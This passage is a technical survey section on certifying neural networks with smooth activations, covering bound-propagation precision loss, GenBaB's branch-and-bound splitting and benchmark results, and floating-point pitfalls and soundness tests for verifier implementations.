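The total loss can be divided exactly among the neurons. Let x\* be the corner of the input box where the final linear function is smallest, and run the network on x\*. For each neuron, take the vertical distance between its true output and the line that back-substitution used, and multiply it by the size of the coefficient aⱼ that the output had at that step. Back-substitution loses precision only when it replaces an output by a line, so

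h(x\*) − bound = |a₁|·gap₁ + … + |aₙ|·gapₙ,

where the sum runs over all nonlinear operations in the network. If h(x\*) is negative, x\* is a counterexample.

In the earlier example with h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), the steep lines lose 0.382 at the first neuron and 0.027 at the second, and these losses add up to the difference between the bound and the true minimum.

This calculation shows which neurons matter but not why their gaps are large. Each cause has its own test:

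| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | compare the lines with the least-area lines on the same range | tune the lines or split the range |
| Inherited ranges | replace the computed ranges with sampled ones | tighten the bounds in earlier layers |
| Decomposition | bound the combined function directly on the same range | use the direct bound |

The second test runs the network on several thousand inputs from the box, records each neuron's smallest and largest value, and recomputes the bound with these ranges. The new bound is not a proof, because the samples can miss values that do occur. But if the bound rises from −0.3 to 0.2, loose ranges are a likely cause of the lost precision, and if it hardly moves, better ranges won't help much. With many input dimensions, random samples rarely push a neuron to its extremes, so the test can exaggerate how much better ranges would help.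 Adding inputs from a gradient search for each neuron's extremes reduces this exaggeration. Replacing the ranges one layer at a time shows the layer where the loss starts.

Replacing one operation's bound with an exact calculation also shows how much precision that bound loses. Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured the distance between the certified bound and the best attack on synthetic attention problems. With 128 tokens, the distance was 0.677 using log-sum-exp bounds for softmax and 0.543 using the exact minimum over the score box, so the softmax bound accounted for about a fifth of it. In full networks, minimizing each attention row separately loosens the bound further, because the rows' worst cases may not all occur for the same input.

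### The cost of decomposing GELU

GELU on [−2, 2] shows how much precision decomposition can lose. Suppose the verifier treats it as the product of x and y = Φ(x), where Φ rises from 0.02275 to 0.97725 on this range. The best bounding lines for Φ are again tangents through the opposite endpoints, and both have slope 0.274. At x = 0, the lower line is at 0.430 and the upper line is at 0.570, while Φ(0) is 0.5.

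The McCormick planes L₁ and U₁ for the product are

0.02275x − 2y + 0.0455 ≤ xy ≤ 0.97725x − 2y + 1.9545.

Since y has a negative coefficient in both, the lower bound needs the upper line for Φ, and the upper bound needs the lower line. At x = 0 this gives

−2 × 0.570 + 0.0455 = −1.09 and −2 × 0.430 + 1.9545 = 1.09.

The vertical gap at zero is therefore about 2.19. Bounding GELU directly, with the chord above and the tangent at zero below, gives a gap of 0.95.

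Most of the loss comes from the product. Even with the exact value of Φ(x), the planes would be 1.91 apart at zero, and the lines for Φ add only 0.28. Tuning the planes helps a little. Averaging the two upper planes cancels y and gives 0.5x + 0.9545, which is the chord. Averaging the two lower planes gives 0.5x − 0.9545, which is parallel to the tangent at zero but 0.95 below it. The tuned decomposition finds the best upper line, but the gap between its bounds is still twice as large as necessary.

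Decomposition also makes the network deeper, which slowed α-CROWN considerably on Mish in the tests by Kern and colleagues.

### How quickly splitting closes the gap

Once the lines are as good as they can be for the range, only a narrower range can reduce the gap further. Let w be the width of the range and M the largest size of the second derivative on it. At a point x, the chord misses the function by at most

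½M(x − l)(u − x).

The chord's error at x is at most ½M(x − l)(u − x), which is largest at the midpoint m, where it equals M·w²/8. The error of the tangent at m is at most ½M(x − m)². These two limits add up to M·w²/8 at every x, so the vertical gap between the two lines is at most M·w²/8 wherever both are valid bounds.

Halving the range therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. For GELU, M is 0.798, the second derivative at zero. The table shows what happens when the verifier repeatedly halves every piece of [−2, 2] and uses the least-area lines on each:

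| Width of each piece | M·w²/8 | Largest gap on any piece |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

The gap never reaches zero, whereas a single split at zero makes a ReLU exact. This difference matters more when many neurons need splitting. Suppose 30 neurons contribute equally to the loss of precision. With ReLUs, removing half of it requires splitting 15 neurons, which can create 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, subproblems. If each split removes only three quarters of a neuron's share, the verifier has to split 20 neurons, which can create about a million.

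Splitting works less well on a decomposed function if the verifier does not update all the ranges. In the GELU example, after the verifier splits x at zero, the planes L₁ and U₁ are 0.95 apart at x = 1 if it keeps the old range for Φ(x), and 0.48 apart if it recomputes that range. With direct bounds, the gap at x = 1 is 0.14.

### GenBaB's search

GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound from ReLU to general nonlinear operations. It first tries to prove the property with tuned bounds alone. If that fails, it keeps a pool of subproblems, each with its own set of input ranges. It takes a batch of subproblems from the pool and chooses a neuron and a splitting point p in each. It then makes two copies of each subproblem, replacing the neuron's range [l, u] with [l, p] in one and [p, u] in the other. It computes a new bound for each copy and returns to the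 pool only those whose bound is not positive. The property is proved when the pool is empty.

Besides tightening the lines, a split gives a constraint that can be used in the bound. In the branch where z ≤ p, the term β(z − p) is never positive if β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on h + β(z − p) is also a lower bound on h. GenBaB adds such a term for each split and tunes β by gradient descent together with the lines. The technique comes from β-CROWN, an earlier method for ReLU networks.

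GenBaB splits the variable that enters an operation rather than the operation itself, so it can handle products, where either factor can be split, and variables that feed several operations, such as an LSTM's cell state.

### Choosing the splitting point

The middle of the range is often a poor place to split. GenBaB instead looks for the point p that minimizes the total area between the lines on the two halves:

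P(p) = area between the lines on [l, p] + area between the lines on [p, u].

For GELU on [−4, 1], the smallest possible area between the linear upper and lower bounds is 2.77 without a split. Splitting at the midpoint, −1.5, reduces the total area only to 1.28, because most of the bend stays in the right half. Splitting at zero reduces it to 0.50, and splitting at the best point, near −0.2, reduces it to 0.42.

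Solving this problem for every neuron in every subproblem would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance. For each pair of l and u between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, it tries many values of p and stores the best one in a table. For operations with two inputs, the step is 0.1 and a volume replaces the area. If a variable feeds several operations, GenBaB adds up their areas or volumes. During verification, it looks up the nearest stored pair, and splits in the middle if the table has no valid point.

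Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 82 for GELU, 112 for sine and about 12 minutes for an LSTM or a vision transformer. The same table can be used for every input to the network. Verification remains sound even if the entries are inaccurate, because the two halves cover the whole range wherever the split falls.

### Choosing the neuron

GenBaB picks the neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. Computing the actual bound would require a full backward pass for every candidate, so the estimate, called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS), reuses results the verifier already has.

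For a candidate neuron z, GenBaB computes new lines only for the operations that z feeds. This gives an inequality h ≥ Az + c for each half of z's range. When the verifier first computed that range, it obtained two linear functions of the network's input that bound z from below and above. GenBaB substitutes the lower one if A is positive and the upper one if A is negative, then takes the minimum over the input box. This skips the layers between z and the input.

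BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, also stops early, but it ignores the term Az instead of carrying it to the input, so its estimates are less precise. A poor estimate from either heuristic wastes time but cannot make the result unsound.

### Results on networks with smooth activations

Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They left out images that untuned CROWN could already certify and images on which an attack succeeded, and kept 100 cases per network. Each run had 300 seconds on one graphics processor. In the table, "4×100" means four layers of 100 neurons, and "simple splitting" means BaBSR with splits in the middle:

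| Network | Tuned bounds, no splitting | Simple splitting | With BBPS | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
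| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

The choice of which neuron to split matters most. Over all 12 networks, simple splitting proved 90 more cases than tuned bounds alone, BBPS added 170, and the table of splitting points added 27. The table helped most on GELU networks. PRIMA, which supports only the sigmoid and tanh networks here, proved none of these cases.

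VeriNet also splits the ranges of sigmoid and tanh neurons, so it is a fairer baseline. On six fully connected MNIST networks with 100 images each, VeriNet proved 279 cases and GenBaB proved 418. Most of the difference comes from the tanh networks, where VeriNet proved 77 cases and GenBaB proved 202.

### LSTMs, vision transformers and power flow

The results for more complicated networks show how much of the gain comes from smooth functions and products. The baseline in the first column is Prover for LSTMs and DeepT for vision transformers, and the last column counts the cases in which no attack succeeded:

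| Network | Baseline | No splitting | ReLU splits only | GenBaB | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MNIST, 7 steps | 63 | 82 | – | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 units | 8 | 16 | – | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 units | 3 | 9 | – | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
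| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power flow | – | 16 | 18 or 21 | 22 | 22 |

Splitting raised GenBaB's total on the transformers from 22 cases to 242, but splitting only the ReLUs already gave 235. The transformer results are therefore weak evidence that splitting products or exponentials helps. On the LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, splitting added only two to five cases per network.

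The power-flow problems are closer to a practical application. A network takes electricity demand as input and outputs a plan for running the power plants, and the verifier has to prove that the plan respects limits on generation and balance. These limits contain sines, products and squares. An attack found a counterexample in one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Splitting only ReLUs proved 18 with α,β-CROWN's usual heuristic and 21 with BBPS.

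GenBaB certified 450 of the 500 images on the small attention network of Wei and colleagues, 455 on the medium one and 232 on the big one. With Wei and colleagues' best softmax bounds, the counts were 406, 358 and 206. On the big network, more than half of the 482 images on which attacks failed remained undecided with GenBaB.

### Where splitting stops helping

On two of the eight MNIST networks, splitting didn't verify any more images. The number of verified images stayed at 62 for a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons and at 65 for a tanh network with six such layers, although attacks failed on 92 and 94 images respectively. Shi and colleagues explain that the bounds on the remaining images were too loose before splitting, possibly because these networks weren't trained for robustness.

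Larger perturbations can have the same effect. When each pixel could change by 8/255, splitting raised the count for the GELU 4×100 network only from 34 to 35, but for sine from 2 to 22.

One reason is that GenBaB updates only the range of the neuron it splits, even though the split usually narrows the ranges of later neurons too. If the diagnosis with sampled ranges suggests inherited width, splitting a neuron in a late layer leaves much of the imprecision in place.

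A better bound on one operation can help more than a long search. For example, Vertex-CROWN outperformed branch and bound on small attention blocks, even though branch and bound had up to 600 seconds per case.

### Narrowing the other ranges after a split

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of fixed ranges. Recomputing all the ranges after a split is slow, taking about 10 seconds per subproblem in the paper's example of a network with three hidden layers. The paper's method takes 0.3 seconds because it reuses the linear bounds that the verifier stored at the start.

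In the branch where z ≤ p, any stored linear lower bound on z must also be at most p. This gives a linear constraint on the network's input, which rules out part of the input box.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] and the split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Since each variable is at least −1, the other can be at most 0. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box to [−1, 0] in both variables and evaluates the stored bounds on the smaller box. For a neuron with input x₁ + 2x₂, this lowers the upper end of the input's range from 3 to 0.

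*Complete clipping* keeps the constraint itself. For any β ≥ 0, the neuron's input is at most

x₁ + 2x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂ + 1),

because the term in brackets is never positive in this branch. The largest value of this expression over the original box is |1 − β| + |2 − β| − β, which is smallest at β = 2, where it equals −1. This is the exact upper end of the range. With one constraint, the best β is always zero or a value at which some coefficient vanishes, so the method finds it by sorting.

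Both versions work with splits of any activation function. On a vision transformer benchmark, clipping raised the share of cases proved from 59% to 61% and cut the average time for proved cases from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds. So far, the gain on networks with general nonlinearities is mostly in speed.

### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also split the network's input box, which narrows every range in the network at once when it recomputes the bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends this for control problems and describes a rule that always halves the box's longest side. With d inputs, halving every side of the box gives 2ᵈ smaller boxes, which is manageable for a controller with six inputs but impossible for an image with 784 pixels.

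Clipping also helps here, because the final linear bound often proves the property on part of a box, and the verifier can cut off that part and split only the rest. On a controller-stability benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, although the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a harder problem with a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN reached its three-day limit without clipping but finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping.

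### Newer rules for choosing splits

Recent work has also sought better ways to choose which neuron to split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) simulates splits on a shortlist of candidates, several levels deep, before choosing one. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the selection rule for ReLU networks. Neither idea depends on ReLU in principle, but with a curved function the verifier must also choose where to split, and it may need to split the same neuron again. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers still typically split piecewise-linear activations. For general nonlinearities, α,β-CROWN's winning entry in the 2026 competition still used GenBaB, according to Ladner and colleagues.

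## Checking that the implemented bounds are sound

A line that bounds an activation function in exact arithmetic can fail to bound it in a program, because most verifiers use floating-point numbers and round after every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used these rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results, and to build networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

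### A nearly empty range in 32-bit arithmetic

A chord's slope is the difference between two outputs divided by the difference between their inputs. If l = u, this is 0/0, which programs evaluate to NaN ("not a number"). If the range is very narrow, rounding errors can dominate the difference between the outputs.

SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is an S-shaped function with its inflection point at zero. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two neighboring inputs at which its 32-bit version decreases:

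| | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 15.00000286 |
| 1 + x, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| 1 + x, in 32 bits | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| SoftSign, exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| SoftSign, in 32 bits | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

Just above 16, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000019 apart. The exact sum at the right end falls halfway between two of them and rounds up, which makes the quotient too small.

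The exact chord has slope 0.0039 and is a lower bound, but the program computes a slope of −0.0208. This is smaller than the curve's slope at either end, so the computed chord passes the tests for both an upper and a lower bound, which is impossible for an exact chord. If the verifier uses the computed chord as the upper line, it is 7 × 10⁻⁸ below SoftSign at the right end. If the verifier takes the output range from the two computed end values, the lower end of that range is above the upper end.

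Rounding error can be much larger in the slope than in the height. For the sigmoid, let l be 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴, about 9 × 10⁻⁸, and let u be the next 32-bit floating-point number. With a correctly rounded exponential, the computed sigmoid jumps from 0.5 at l to 0.50000006 at u, so the chord's computed slope is 8,388,608 instead of 0.25. Back-substitution multiplies the neuron's input by this slope, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ in the input becomes an error of 0.8 in the bound.

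Using constant bounds on very narrow ranges fixes this, provided the constants include a margin for rounding. For the sigmoid, using them on every range narrower than 0.0001 leaves a gap of at most 0.000025 between the bounds, apart from rounding. In the SoftSign example, each computed value is within 2⁻²³ (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷) of the exact one. Lowering the value at the left end and raising the value at the right end by this amount gives the sound bounds 0.93749988 and 0.93750006.

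### Tangents, saturation, library functions and tables

When the bisection for a tangent point stops, only one end of the remaining interval is known to give a valid line. Returning the other end produces a false bound. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], returning that end after two trials would leave the upper line 0.084 too low at x = −2. Further trials shrink this error but do not remove it. The program should return the end that passed the test, recompute the line's height at the opposite end of the input range, and shift the line by any shortfall plus a margin for rounding.

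A saturated sigmoid causes a different problem because, in 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e⁻ˣ rounds to 1 once x exceeds about 16.6. The computed sigmoid is then exactly 1, and its slope, computed as σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), is 0. On [17, 20], the computed chord is the constant 1, which is not a valid lower bound because the sigmoid never reaches 1. Formulas that divide by 1 − σ(x), such as the one for the parallel tangent, return infinity. Computing the slope as σ(x)σ(−x) avoids the zero slope. The verifier can also use constant bounds instead, with 1 as the upper bound and the largest 32-bit number below 1, about 0.99999994, as the lower bound.

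The accuracy of exp and tanh depends on the mathematical library that computes them. Manino and colleagues describe two libraries for C programs. MUSL guarantees correct rounding for the square root but only a small error for other functions, while CORE-MATH provides correctly rounded functions based on formally verified algorithms. The processor's rounding setting controls single operations such as addition, so rounding downwards does not make a library's exponential a lower bound. The verifier has to widen each result by the library's error limit. If the library rounds correctly, moving to the next 32-bit number outwards is enough.

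A table of precomputed lines fails when the program uses an entry for a slightly wider range than the one it was made for. The sigmoid's upper tangent for l = −2 has slope 0.204, while the curve's slope at −2 is 0.105. If the range actually starts at −2.01, the stored line is 0.001 below the curve at that point. The program must therefore round the range outwards to the next table entry, not to the nearest one.

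The program can correct most of these errors by choosing the slope first, however inaccurate it is, then computing a sound intercept for exactly that slope, as SLiR does, and rounding the intercept outwards.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the deployed network

Back-substitution adds up thousands of products. These sums also need outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. If the software does not support this, the verifier can subtract a limit on the total rounding error from its lower bound. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, this limit is roughly n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, it is about 0.0006.

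Outward rounding makes the proof valid for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a sound bound on the exact output need not contain the output of the deployed network. Hardware, software and batch size can change the order of additions, which affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the program subtracts first. All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested missed changes in a network's behavior that depended on the precision or the order of operations.

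If the deployed program uses a fixed precision and order of operations, the verifier can follow the same steps and account for their rounding. It can also prove a margin larger than the network's possible rounding error. Uddin and colleagues estimate this error at about 10⁻¹³ for their small networks in 64-bit arithmetic, and require margins of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁶ in many of their exact proofs. They also construct a claim with no margin that their exact solver proves but the running program violates by about 10⁻¹⁶.

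### Activation properties that fail in 32 bits

SoftSign's failure to increase is one of several failures that Manino and colleagues found. They listed 57 properties that hold for ten activation functions in exact arithmetic, including linear bounds, monotonicity, symmetry, limits on how fast the function changes, and relations with the inverse function. They then checked the 32-bit versions of the functions by brute force over the possible inputs and found that only 44 of the properties hold. For library functions such as the exponential, logarithm and square root, 42 of 58 properties hold.

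These properties fail because rounding can reverse the order of two nearly equal values or break an exact equality. For example, log(exp(x)) should equal x, but for x = 10⁻¹⁰, exp(x) rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The mathematical rules for tangents and chords remain valid, but the function values a program computes may lack the properties those rules depend on.

Checking the network's code directly would cover these effects, but current tools are not ready for it. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 neural network programs, ranging from single activation functions to full networks. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%.

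### Samples and safety factors

A line fitted to samples is a sound bound if it is then shifted far enough to hold over the whole interval. To guarantee this, LinSyn uses a solver, Prover uses a list of points where the largest violation can occur, and SOL uses a limit on steepness. As an example of a steepness limit, suppose a line with slope 0.204 is on or above the sigmoid at 10,001 evenly spaced points on [−2, 2]. The gap changes at a rate of at most 0.204, and no input in the interval is more than 0.0002 from a sample. The sigmoid can therefore rise above the line by at most 0.000041 between samples, so raising the line by 0.00005 gives a proven upper bound, apart from rounding error.

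Multiplying the largest sampled error by a safety factor gives only an estimate. Zhang and colleagues do this with 30 samples in their 2026 work on certified mechanistic interpretability, and they call their estimate "empirically sound" because no attack contradicted the reported results.

In their own tests, they verified GPT-2's next-word prediction with a safety factor of 1.5 on a sampled quantity, and an attack found counterexamples to two certificates. After they raised the factor to 2, the attack found none, but the share of cases certified at the largest perturbation fell from 54% to 40%. Since they chose the new factor to remove the known counterexamples, finding none afterward is weak evidence that 2 is large enough.

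Zhang and colleagues also argue that soundness holds by construction, because they can prove a limit on the approximation error that is much larger than the sampled estimate. This does not follow, because the true error could be within the proved limit and still exceed the estimate.

### How to test an implementation

The first test samples each operation densely over many random ranges. It compares both lines with the function at evenly spaced points, at the ends of the range, and at touching and inflection points. The test should use higher precision than the verifier. On [17, 20], for example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid to 1, so a 32-bit test would miss that the lower line 1 is false. Sampling quickly finds ordinary formula errors, such as the misprinted tanh formula in the SLiR paper, which gives a line that is 0.134 too low.

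A test that finds no violations is evidence of soundness, not proof. Uddin and colleagues built a small network for which a false claim passes a test on a grid of 40,401 points, because the violations lie in a band 0.0006 wide between neighboring grid points.

Random ranges rarely include the cases most likely to break the code, so the tester should add them by hand. For the sigmoid, these include:

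| Input range | Possible failure | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| l = u | slope of 0/0 | constant bounds |
| l and the next 32-bit number | huge or negative slope | constant bounds |
| [17, 20] | lower line equal to 1 | lower line below the sigmoid |
| [−200, 200] | overflow in the exponential | finite, sound lines |
| one end infinite | infinite or undefined slope | constants 0 and 1 |
| one end NaN | false "verified" answer | "unknown" |

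Kern and colleagues report that in the SLiR experiments, α-CROWN returned NaN, an undefined value, on the networks with LogLog activations. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a program that answers "verified" unless the lower bound is at most zero would answer "verified" when the bound is NaN. The program should instead answer "verified" only if the lower bound is greater than zero.

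Next, the tester compares the whole verifier with an exact solver on networks small enough for both. Uddin and colleagues did this on a ReLU network, where CROWN and the exact solver gave the same certified radii, 0.5 and 0.0996. This comparison checks that both programs encode the same network and property but does not test the bounds for smooth functions.

On larger networks, the tester can compare each certified radius with the smallest perturbation an attack finds. A certified radius above the attack's radius exposes an error, provided that both use the same inputs, scaling and distance measure. The tester should recompute the counterexample in higher precision, because a margin very close to zero may have the wrong sign. The tester has to compare the results image by image, because a verifier may prove fewer images robust than the attack leaves unbroken and still give a false proof for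 an image on which the attack succeeded.

### Bugs in existing verifiers

Attacks can miss counterexamples, so Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with counterexamples planted in advance. They kept 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, across 26 networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. A verifier that reports any of these cases as verified has a bug.

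The benchmark exposed false proofs in α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT. On two networks with average pooling, both reported proofs of all ten planted cases when splitting activations. The bug was in auto_LiRPA, the library that both use to compute bounds. It treated the pooling window as always moving by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when the window moved by a different amount. The developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that even operations that need no approximation, such as average pooling, need tests.

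The 2023 version of the verifier Marabou gave false proofs for all ten cases on a tanh network and for 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected that the interaction with an external solver caused the errors, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown.

The 2025 verification competition included a version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues list only ReLU as its activation, so it does not test bounds for smooth functions. A developer who adds such bounds should also test them on the sigmoid and tanh networks from the original benchmark, or train new networks with planted counterexamples.

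Machine-checked proofs can reduce how much code users have to trust. *TorchLean* contains a sound core for interval bounds and builds CROWN-style linear bounds on the same formal description of the network. It can also take bounds from an external verifier. A checker in Lean then repeats the calculation for each operation and accepts the bounds only if they match its results or meet the required conditions. A proof about real numbers, such as the Z3 proofs of bounding rules written by language models, rules out errors in the formula but not rounding errors in the program that applies it.
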